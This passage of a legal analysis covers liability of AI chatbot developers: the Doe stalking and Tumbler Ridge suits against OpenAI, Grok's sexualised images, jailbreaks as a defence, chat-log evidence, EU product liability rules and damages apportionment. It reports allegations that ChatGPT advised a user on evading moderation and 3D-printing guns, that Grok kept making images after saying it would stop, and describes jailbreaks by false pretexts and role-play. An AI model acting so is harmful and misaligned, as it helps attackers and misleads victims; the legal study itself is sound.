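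- On 14 November a support employee called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said that OpenAI was reviewing it. She heard nothing more.

His messages then became more threatening. On 31 December he allegedly had ChatGPT encode a message suggesting that she was dead, and sent it to her and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

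Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment. The August flag has limited legal value, although its conflict with the decision to restore the account will attract attention. Under section 34, the harm has to result from the risk that made the conduct careless. A company warned about weapons would not obviously know that a user will send humiliating reports about a former girlfriend. The flag may also have been a false alarm. One conversation title that Doe treats as sinister in the complaint, "Fetal suffocation calculation", could relate to the user's theories about sleep apnea in pregnancy, which appear in the complaint's list of his files, though another title, "Violence list expansion", is harder to explain innocently.

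Doe's November letter is much better evidence. It identified the user, the victim and the method, and the later threats were more of the conduct she had described. But even if OpenAI had acted on the letter, it could not have prevented the reports the user had already circulated, so this part of her claim covers only what happened afterwards.

She has other difficulties. Negligent entrustment usually involves an object such as a car or a gun, and a court would have to extend it to an online account. The tort also traditionally covers physical harm, while her losses are mainly distress and damage to her reputation. OpenAI can argue that he would have stalked her anyway. She answers that he could not have produced so many official-looking documents so quickly without the chatbot. She did not have his chat logs when she sued, so her allegations, which are still unproven, rely on what he sent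 her and on emails he copied to her.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at a school, and then herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

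OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described scenes of gun violence. Employees discussed telling the police, but the company decided not to, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report. She got around the ban by opening a second account.

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their relatives are suing OpenAI in federal court in California. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that thirty more plaintiffs joined in September 2026, bringing the total to 37 claims. British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province itself sued on 21 September. It alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify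 the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

These suits differ from Doe's because OpenAI did close the account. The plaintiffs allege that it was at fault for telling nobody outside the company and for not keeping the account holder from coming back. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies having a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

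That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976). A patient had told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified. Nobody warned her, and the patient killed her. The California Supreme Court held that the therapist's relationship with the patient created a duty to use reasonable care to protect the woman.

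OpenAI's distinction between itself and a therapist is reasonable. A therapist examines a patient and has the training to judge a threat, whereas a chatbot company has text from strangers, much of it fiction or bravado. A general duty to report violent messages could send the police to the homes of many harmless people. But the plaintiffs don't need a rule that broad. They can argue that OpenAI's staff had already picked out this user from millions and recommended a report. They can also argue that the company helped to create the danger, which would give them a claim without any special relationship. *Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT gave the user advice on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on 3D-printing guns.

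OpenAI says the plaintiffs have quoted her chats selectively. According to Bot Mutiny, the company counts over 1,800 refusals and over 500 suggestions that she seek professional help. OpenAI says her use fell by over 90% after she complained about the newer, more cautious versions. These figures are evidence that the safeguards often worked and that ChatGPT may have contributed little to the attack. But the refusals are also a long record of what she asked for, and OpenAI has to explain why they did not lead to closer attention.

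The victims also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the killer, which generally requires knowing and substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled under a federal terrorism statute that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack by failing to remove the group's supporters. That precedent should help OpenAI, although Twitter had not written the group's messages, whereas a chatbot generates its own replies.

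The cases may leave California before a judge decides any of this. In its September motions, OpenAI argued that the courts of British Columbia should hear them because the witnesses, the records and the public interest are mainly there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Corley refused to keep the chats sealed, apart from narrow redactions of material such as tactical advice (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). A less redacted version of OpenAI's motion became public on 7 December, when the requests to dismiss were still pending.

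### Sexualised images made with Grok

In December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Many replied to a photograph and asked Grok to put the person in a bikini. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

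Musk's comparison with uploading leaves out xAI's part in making the images. A person who uploads a picture has already made or found it, whereas Grok created these pictures on request. Most of these users had not bypassed a safeguard. Their requests were short and public, which makes it hard to call the use unforeseeable. In mid-January X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. That change suggests a safer design was feasible, though a court may restrict how plaintiffs use it as evidence.

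Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York that month. She alleged that Grok kept producing sexualised images of her after she objected and it replied that it would stop. One was allegedly made from a photograph taken when she was 14. If she can prove that xAI received her objection, she has a claim based on the warning as well as one based on the images. Grok's reply alone may not show that any employee knew of her objection.

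xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of use required her to bring her claims there. St. Clair was in an unusual position for the victim of someone else's prompts, because she also had an account with the service and had accepted its terms. A clause about where to sue can bind her as a user, but it is no evidence that she was at fault for what strangers asked Grok to make.

Warnings about this kind of abuse now matter more because many online platforms must remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress created this duty in the Take It Down Act in 2025, before the Grok images appeared, but it took effect only in May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty, and the Act does not itself give victims damages.

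### When a jailbreak helps the defence

A developer gains little from proving a jailbreak if the output was public information. It does better to argue that the attacker could have found the same facts elsewhere. If it stresses how hard the attacker worked to get them from the model, it invites the question of why it had tried to block them.

The jailbreak argument helps a developer most against a claim of tailored help. In Case B, a request for a plan to enter a particular building would be sinister from a burglar but sensible from a security consultant. The attacker's lie changed how the request looked, so the developer can say that its model responded reasonably to the information it had. The woman would reply that burglars can be expected to lie. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October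 2026 allege that some of its safeguards are easy to circumvent. Proof that a safeguard was easy to circumvent would make the attacker's lie a reason for building a better one.

The same lie is a much weaker defence for a developer that has received a warning. Suppose the woman had written to the company a week before the break-in, attached the man's threats and given his account name. His story about being a consultant might still have fooled the model, but an employee who had her letter should not have believed it, because the letter revealed what he was hiding. The developer would have to defend its handling of the letter, perhaps by showing that it could not verify her claims in time or that it had restricted the account while it checked.

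A jailbreak can serve as a warning to the developer that a user intends harm. If a man asks for help with a break-in, is refused, and returns minutes later claiming to be a security consultant, the developer's records contain evidence of both his purpose and his deception. The developer could miss one such exchange among millions without being careless. But if its software flagged the exchange and an employee then left the account open, the records that show the man tricked the model also show what the employee could have read.

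## Who has to prove what happened

The woman attacked in Case B has never seen the conversation in which the model helped plan the break-in. The developer has the chat log and knows which version of the model replied, what hidden instructions it had, and whether any safety software flagged the attacker. Without these records, she would struggle to show that the safeguard was weak. A developer that has lost them would also struggle to show that the attacker tricked the model. If neither side can prove its account, the result depends on who has the burden of proof, because that side loses on a disputed fact if it can't prove it.

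Users can usually read their own chats, so the woman in Case A is better placed. But she may have deleted the conversation, or kept only a screenshot without the earlier messages. Asking the chatbot again may not reproduce the answer, because a model's output is normally partly random and the developer may have replaced the model since.

A failed attempt to reproduce an output proves little. If a model gives a false dose once in 1,000 answers, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 repeats will never produce it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A statistical rule of thumb is that if an output does not appear in *n* independent tries, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. If a developer's expert asks 300 times without seeing the false dose, the rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean many dangerous answers from a popular chatbot.

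### Telling a hallucination from an induced output

An output can be both a hallucination and the result of a jailbreak, so a court needs evidence on each point. To find out whether the dose was false, it can compare the figure with a medical reference. To find out whether the user induced it, the court needs much more:

- the whole conversation, including any refusals and any text the user pasted in
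- the earlier chats and saved preferences that the model could draw on
- the hidden instructions from the developer or deployer, and any web pages the model read, which might contain a planted command
- the exact model version, with its settings and filters
- complaints from other people who received similar output

An expert with access to the old model can then run an experiment. She asks the plain question many times and records how often the harmful output appears, a rate of *p*₀. Then she replays the user's actual conversation many times and gets a rate of *p*₁. If the user's wording never prevents the harmful output, the share of the outputs in the second test that are due to the wording is:

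(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Suppose the woman in Case A had told the model to play a doctor who never declines a question. If the plain question produces a false dose twice in 1,000 tries and the role-play produces one ten times, the role-play accounts for 80% of the false doses its users receive. If the role-play produces only three false doses in 1,000 tries, it accounts for a third, and she would more likely than not have received a false dose anyway. The share passes 50% when the role-play more than doubles the rate. American courts often use the same arithmetic when someone blames an illness on a chemical.

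The experiment cannot show why the user chose those words. A misspelt drug name might raise the error rate as much as a role-play does, but a spelling mistake is not a jailbreak. The court has to read the conversation to judge the user's purpose. In Case B, the refusal and the new identity that followed it point to deception. But if the model also complies with the plain request in half of the tests, its safeguards were already weak without the attacker's story.

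Asking the chatbot why it gave an answer is a poor substitute for any of this, because its explanation is also generated text and may itself be a hallucination.

### Orders to produce chat logs

*Doe v. OpenAI*, the stalking case, produced an unusually early discovery order. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), filed the day after the complaint, asked for the complete chat logs and account records of Doe's former boyfriend. It alleged that only OpenAI had access to the logs showing the full extent of his conduct, and that Doe needed them to learn what he was planning.

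On 13 April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers copies of the logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He also ordered the company to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court was to consider a longer injunction. This was an emergency order to protect someone who said she was in danger, so it does not establish that every victim can get a stranger's chats within days. The judge made no finding in the order on whether OpenAI was at fault.

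A developer may object that another user's conversations are private. The federal Stored Communications Act stops some online services from giving the contents of messages to private litigants. Courts have not settled whether it covers a conversation in which the company's own model writes half the messages. Courts can reduce the intrusion by redacting the logs and restricting who may read them, as Judge Corley did in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

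In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve all ChatGPT outputs. Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might have infringed copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). On 5 January 2026 the court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

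Such a sample could help the woman in Case A show how often people who ask about doses get a false figure. It would not help a developer prove that she had used a jailbreak, because that requires her own log.

### Penalties for destroying evidence

A company must start preserving relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A letter like the one Doe sent in November 2025 could trigger that duty for a developer. The duty should cover the old model and its filters as well as the chat log, because an expert cannot run the experiment above without them.

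Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for lost electronic records. It applies if a party should have kept the records, did not take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear about the loss. Harsher penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge may then presume that the lost records were unfavourable, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the case against that party.

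This distinction favours a developer with an automatic deletion schedule. If it erases old chats after 30 days and carelessly fails to suspend the schedule when a lawyer writes, the victim gets some help but no presumption. To get the presumption, she would need evidence of intent, such as an employee deleting the log after reading the letter.

California's state courts, where many of the ChatGPT cases are pending, can also punish a party that destroys evidence by fining it, excluding its evidence, treating disputed facts as proved or ending its case. Jurors may draw their own conclusions if the destruction was wilful. But in *Cedars-Sinai v. Superior Court* (1998), the California Supreme Court refused to let a litigant bring a separate tort claim against an opponent for intentionally destroying evidence, partly because these penalties already existed. The penalties apply to plaintiffs too,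 so a user who wipes his account after hiring a lawyer may damage his case.

### The default rule, and who proves misuse

In an American civil case, the plaintiff normally has to prove that each part of her claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. She loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The defendant has the same burden for its affirmative defences, including comparative fault.

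States differ on who must prove whether a product was misused. In Maryland, the absence of misuse is part of the plaintiff's claim. The leading case is *Ellsworth v. Sherne Lingerie* (1985), in which a woman's nightgown caught fire at her stove while she was wearing it inside out. The state's highest court held that misuse is not an affirmative defence, because a plaintiff must already prove that the product was unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use. It also held that her use was foreseeable. An Indiana statute instead makes unexpected misuse a defence that the seller must prove, and it covers misuse by "any other person" as well as by the victim. A developer could therefore raise it against the woman in Case B, even though she never used the model.

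California divides the burden of proof between plaintiff and defendant. Under its model jury instructions, a plaintiff who claims that a product was less safe than consumers expect must show that the product failed during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use or misuse. But a defendant that blames the harm entirely on misuse must prove that misuse was the sole cause.

The difference decides cases where the log is missing. Suppose a user dies after a conversation that nobody preserved, and the evidence on whether he used an elaborate and unforeseeable jailbreak is evenly balanced. In Maryland the product claim fails because his family has not shown that the use was foreseeable. In Indiana the developer has to prove misuse and has not done so, so its defence fails, although the family still has to prove that the model was defective.

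### Inferring fault or a defect from the accident

Courts have developed several ways to help plaintiffs who cannot get direct evidence. One of the oldest is res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and hit a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless.

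California's version has three conditions. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness, something under the defendant's control must have caused it, and the plaintiff's own voluntary conduct must not have contributed to it. If the plaintiff proves all three, the court presumes carelessness until the defendant produces evidence of care. The jury then weighs both sides' evidence, and the plaintiff still has the burden of proof.

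Hallucinations usually fail the first condition, because even a careful developer cannot prevent all of them. The woman in Case A would need an expert to testify that carefully built models almost never get the dose of this painkiller wrong. To show that the developer had control, she could argue that the model runs on its servers. The developer would reply that she wrote the prompt, and she could then use her log to show that she asked an ordinary question. The doctrine does not fit Case B at all, because a convincing lie can jailbreak even a carefully built model.

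The malfunction doctrine allows a similar inference about a product. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability lets a jury infer a defect without identifying it if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else. If a new kettle explodes the first time someone boils water in it, that person does not have to identify the faulty part.

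In *Speller v. Sears* (2003), a woman died in a house fire that started in her kitchen. Her family blamed the refrigerator's wiring, and the defendants blamed grease on the stove. New York's highest court let the case go to a jury because the family's experts had ruled out the stove. A plaintiff suing a developer would have to rule out a jailbreak in the same way, which she often can't do without the log.

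Even with the log, the doctrine fits a model imperfectly, because courts use it mostly for things that broke, and a hallucinating model is running as usual. It fits best when a model plainly fails at a simple task. If a chatbot sold as a medicine reference misstates a dose printed on every packet, a jury could reasonably infer a defect without learning which part of the training went wrong. The inference is much weaker for a general chatbot asked about a rare drug interaction.

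### Barker v. Lull

The most useful doctrine for a victim in California comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a building site when it began to tip. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. The California Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that the manufacturer has most of the evidence about the design.

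This reasoning applies strongly to a model, because the developer knows what it tested, which safeguards it rejected and how much they would have cost. In Case A, the developer would have to justify releasing the chatbot without a dose lookup. If its records were missing or unclear on that point, it would lose.

The burden shifts only if the plaintiff is suing over a product, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is one. She must also bring a strict liability claim, because the shift does not apply to negligence, and must first show that the design was a substantial factor in her injury. If the parties in Case B disagree about whether the attacker got his plan through a weak safeguard or through a deception that no safeguard would have caught, the woman still has to prove that the weakness mattered. Most states have not adopted *Barker* and instead require the plaintiff to prove that a safer design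 was available.

### Silent defendants and missing witnesses

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious, so he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The California Supreme Court held that everyone who had charge of him could be called on to explain what had happened. At the new trial, those who gave evidence said they had seen nothing, and the judge held all the defendants liable.

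Like Ybarra, the woman in Case B could not observe what happened. But Ybarra's medical staff had jointly taken charge of a patient who depended on them, while the developer and the attacker had no shared duty towards her. Courts have rarely extended *Ybarra* far beyond such relationships. *Ybarra* would fit better if a hospital put a developer's model in its own software and a patient received the wrong dose. The patient could argue that the hospital and the developer should explain whose settings had caused the error. An ordinary chatbot user has a weaker argument, because he was awake and wrote the prompts.

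In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail fired towards Charles Summers at almost the same time, and a pellet hit his eye. He could not show whose gun it had come from. The California Supreme Court required each man to prove that he was not responsible, because both had been careless and only one had probably caused the injury. If two carelessly built chatbots had each told the woman in Case A a wrong dose, and she could not remember which one she followed, she could use the same rule.

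*Summers* does not help her choose between a hallucination and a jailbreak. It requires proof that every defendant was careless, but here the parties dispute whether the developer was careless, and the other suspect may be the plaintiff herself. It also does not fit Case B, where the developer and the attacker may both have contributed to the same injury.

The closest case to one with a missing chat log is *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). Morris Haft and his five-year-old son drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs, and nobody saw how. California law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign saying there was none, and it had done neither. The motel argued that the family could not show that a lifeguard would have prevented the deaths. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a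 witness.

A court could treat monitoring software the same way. If a developer had a duty to watch for signs of suicide and did not, its failure deprived the user of protection and left no record of what the monitoring would have shown. A California appeals court used related reasoning in *Galanek v. Wismar* (1999), where a lawyer had failed to preserve the crashed car his client needed as evidence against the manufacturer.

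*Haft* applies only if the plaintiff proves that the defendant breached a duty to keep watch. No general American rule requires a chatbot company to monitor or store every conversation, and a company that offers a private mode for privacy reasons has not obviously done anything wrong. *Haft* therefore cannot help a plaintiff whose only complaint is that there is no log. The plaintiff's argument is much stronger if the company switched off monitoring that it had promised for teenagers or that a statute required.

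### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union wrote some of these ideas into *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability directive. The new directive originally applied to products marketed after 9 December 2026, but *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December 2026", which includes products marketed on 9 December. The old rules continue to apply to earlier products. A chatbot launched years ago could still come under the new rules if the company modifies it substantially, because a recital (an explanatory note before the articles) treats such a modification as a new release.

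Article 4 lists software as a product, and a recital confirms that this includes AI systems that customers use over the internet. The American dispute about whether a chatbot is a service therefore matters much less in Europe. But the same recital says that information is not a product. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured. The EU's Court of Justice held that the false advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

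The developer in Case A would compare the chatbot's false dose to the newspaper column. The better answer is that the woman is complaining about the software, which made up the figure itself, unlike a printing press that only reproduces advice someone wrote. No court has yet applied the new directive to a hallucination, so the developer's argument might still succeed.

The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and private data. It does not cover damage to reputation, so Robby Starbuck could not have used it for his claim against Google.

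#### Defects and foreseeable use

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court has to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the European Union's recitals, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the predictable behaviour of children. A teenager who says his questions are for a story could well fit this description, but an adult who forges documents for a week probably would not.

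The recitals also weaken the hallucination defence. They state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes, and that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But the directive does not make every false answer a defect. Article 7 provides that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a competitor's lower hallucination rate would be useful evidence but would not prove a defect on its own.

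#### Disclosure and presumptions

Article 10 starts from the usual rule that the victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its data, such as a table of every similar complaint. The defendant can also request evidence from the victim, which might include chats from her other accounts.

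A presumption treats a fact as proved until the other side disproves it. Article 10 requires courts to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant does not disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

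The first presumption is the most important for chat logs. If the developer in Case B refused to hand over the attacker's conversation, the court would presume that the model was defective, and the developer would have to disprove it. But Article 9 only covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes a log the company deleted months earlier. The victim would then need a national rule on destroyed evidence or one of the other presumptions.

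A missing log could count under the second presumption if a safety rule had required the product to keep it. The recitals give this example, but the logging rules in the EU's AI Act are aimed at high-risk systems, which ordinary chatbots usually are not. The third presumption, for obvious malfunctions, resembles the American malfunction doctrine, and the recitals illustrate it with an exploding glass bottle. For this presumption, the recitals limit foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour, so using a product to plan a burglary would not qualify.

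Once the victim has established a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. An excessive dose of some painkillers, for example, typically causes liver damage. But a suicide has many possible causes, so the presumption would help a bereaved family less.

Article 10(4) adds a more general rule for complex cases. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the victim shows that they are likely but still faces excessive difficulties in proving them despite the disclosure. According to the recitals, machine learning can be a source of such difficulties, and the victim need not explain how the AI system works. "Likely" is meant to be a lower standard than the usual one in countries that require a high degree of probability, but the directive gives no percentage.

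The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions, so a developer with a clear log of a jailbreak can still use it as evidence. Under Article 13, an attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the liability of a company whose product was defective, but the log may show that there was no defect.

#### The development-risk exemption

Under Article 11, a company escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, and what the company itself knew is irrelevant.

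This exemption rarely covers a hallucination. Researchers have written about false answers for years, and a defect that could have been discovered doesn't qualify just because nobody could repair it. A completely new kind of jailbreak is more likely to qualify. But the relevant period continues for as long as the developer can update the model, so once researchers publish the technique, the developer can no longer claim that nobody could have discovered the weakness. The developer also can't avoid liability by proving that a defect arose after release if the cause was software or an update under its control.

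#### National adoption

A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states had to have theirs in force by 9 December 2026. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, since updated) reports that, as of 17 August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and eight other countries had published bills. Germany followed in October with a law that applies from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

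An Austrian victim could not rely directly on the directive against a private company, since directives bind states. But Austrian courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

The national versions also differ on proof. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Swedish and Finnish drafts dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which would make the presumption easier to use. Germany's draft keeps the development-risk exemption, while Finland's has none. Freeman and colleagues explain that the Danish draft lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents, whereas the Finnish draft limits orders to existing evidence. A victim in Finland might therefore find it harder to get a table of similar complaints, but might also have less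 need of one to win.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The new directive covers defective products, so a victim who sues for carelessness or defamation still depends on national rules of proof. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have eased the burden in those cases too. EUbusiness calls its main rule a "presumption of causality". If a victim showed that someone had broken a relevant obligation, and that a causal link with the AI system's performance was reasonably likely, the court could presume that the breach had caused the damage. The defendant could rebut this by proving another cause. The rule would have applied to developers and users, and to harms such as loss of privacy.

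The proposal would have helped less with the first step, since the victim would still have had to show the breach. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act regulates what companies must do, but does not specify who has to prove in court that a chatbot caused an injury.

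In China, too, the victim usually bears the burden of proof, because ordinary fault liability is the general rule. However, Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that a developer denying copyright infringement may have to produce its training records.

### One hundred claims without individual evidence

The effect of a burden of proof is easier to see in a group of cases. Suppose 100 people sue a developer over harmful outputs. Sixty asked ordinary questions and 40 used jailbreaks, but nobody can tell who did which. Assume for simplicity that the developer ought to pay only the 60 who asked ordinary questions.

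If each plaintiff has to prove ordinary use, all 100 lose, and the court wrongly rejects 60 valid claims. If the developer has to prove a jailbreak instead, all 100 win, and the developer wrongly pays 40 of them.

Courts are reluctant to decide a case on a bare statistic, so the 60% may not meet a plaintiff's burden even though it is more likely than not. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off the road at night. She showed that the defendant was the only company licensed to run buses on that street, but the highest court in Massachusetts held that this was not enough to prove the bus was the company's. A court that accepted the 60% would find for all 100 plaintiffs and make 40 mistakes, the same result as putting the burden on the developer.

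Now suppose the developer must produce its logs, and they survive for 90 of the 100 claims, with the same mix of valid claims and jailbreaks as in the full set. We can tell from the logs that 54 of these cases involved ordinary questions and 36 involved jailbreaks. The burden of proof then matters only in the remaining ten cases, six of which are valid claims.

| Evidence | Who has the burden | Valid claims rejected | Jailbreak claims paid | Wrong results |
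|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logs | Plaintiff | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| No logs | Developer | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 90 logs | Plaintiff | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 90 logs | Developer | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Producing the logs prevents far more mistakes than moving the burden does. Real logs are less clear, and many conversations resemble Case C. If courts misread one log in ten, the totals in the last two rows each increase by nine mistakes, to 15 and 13, which are still much lower than 60 and 40.

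The advantage of putting the burden on the developer also depends on the share of claims that are valid. If only 30 of the 100 were valid and there were no logs, that rule would produce 70 wrong results and the ordinary rule 30. The rule might itself lower the share of valid claims, since people who had used jailbreaks would have more reason to sue if they expected to win.

When the developer has all the logs, the burden of proof affects what it chooses to reveal. Suppose no court can order disclosure and the plaintiffs have kept no copies. If the burden is on the plaintiffs, the developer can defeat all 100 claims by staying silent. If the burden is on the developer, it will produce the 40 logs that show jailbreaks and lose the other 60 cases, so all 100 will be decided correctly.

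The rule on lost logs creates a similar incentive. If plaintiffs bear the burden of proof whenever a log is missing, a developer can defeat valid claims by quietly losing the logs that support them. A presumption against the developer removes that incentive, but it also gives the company a reason to store users' private conversations for years in case one leads to a lawsuit. A court could limit this storage by applying the presumption only to conversations the company had a specific reason to keep, such as those its own software had flagged.

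## Dividing the damages between developer, deployer and user

A jury that blames more than one party must assign each a percentage of the fault. State law then determines how much the victim can collect from each, which matters most when one party cannot pay.

Suppose the attacker in Case B had reached the model through an app sold by a home-security company, the deployer. The injured woman sues for negligence and proves $10 million in losses, of which $4 million is economic, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and $6 million is noneconomic, mainly pain and distress. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the attacker, 30% to the developer for its weak safeguard, and 10% to the deployer for ignoring an alert about the conversation. The attacker is in prison and has no money.

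### When the attacker cannot pay

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages. The developer owes $3 million and the deployer $1 million, so the woman collects $4 million and does not recover the attacker's $6 million share.

Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole $10 million from any one defendant, including a developer that was only 30% at fault. The usual justification is that the developer's carelessness helped cause the entire injury. If someone has to bear the risk that the attacker can't pay, a careless company seems a better choice than an innocent victim.

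California uses a mixture of the two. Its voters adopted the rule in 1986 as Proposition 51, which criticised the practice of suing relatively blameless defendants because they had money. Under section 1431.2, reprinted in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1431.2*, liability for noneconomic damages is several only, while liability for economic damages remains joint. In Case B the calculation has three steps:

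1. The developer and the deployer are each liable for all the economic damages, so the woman collects the full $4 million.
2. For the noneconomic damages, the developer owes 30% of $6 million, or $1.8 million, and the deployer owes 10%, or $0.6 million.
3. She collects $4 million + $1.8 million + $0.6 million = $6.4 million.

The missing $3.6 million is the attacker's 60% of the noneconomic damages.

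A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually recover the excess from the others, a right called contribution. If the developer paid the full $10 million, it could in theory recover $6 million from the attacker, but he has no money. California courts divide the share of a defendant who can't pay fairly among those who can. If the court divides it in proportion to fault, the developer bears three-quarters of the total loss and the deployer one quarter, so the deployer must repay the developer $2.5 million.

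| Rule | Woman collects | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Woman goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $4 million | $3 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| Joint and several liability | $10 million | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | Nothing |
| California's mixed rule | $6.4 million | $4.8 million | $1.6 million | $3.6 million |

Other states set different thresholds. In Texas, a defendant is generally jointly liable only if it was more than 50% at fault, so this developer would owe $3 million.

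A strict product liability claim may also produce different figures in California. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a bicycle case, an appeals court held that a company that sells a defective product is jointly liable with the other companies in its supply chain, even for noneconomic damages. If the deployer in Case B went bankrupt, the developer might have to cover the deployer's $0.6 million as well. It is less clear how this rule works when a criminal is also at fault.

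### People outside the lawsuit

The California Supreme Court applied the mixed rule in *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992). Mark DaFonte, aged 15, was working at a ranch when the conveyor belt of a grape harvester pulled in his arm. The jury assigned 45% of the fault to the ranch, 40% to the harvester's manufacturer and 15% to the boy. It put his economic loss at $355,000 and his noneconomic loss at $300,000. The trial court first subtracted $98,250, or 15% of the total, for his own fault. It then subtracted $135,000 for the ranch's 45% share of the noneconomic damages and ordered the manufacturer to pay the remaining $421,750.

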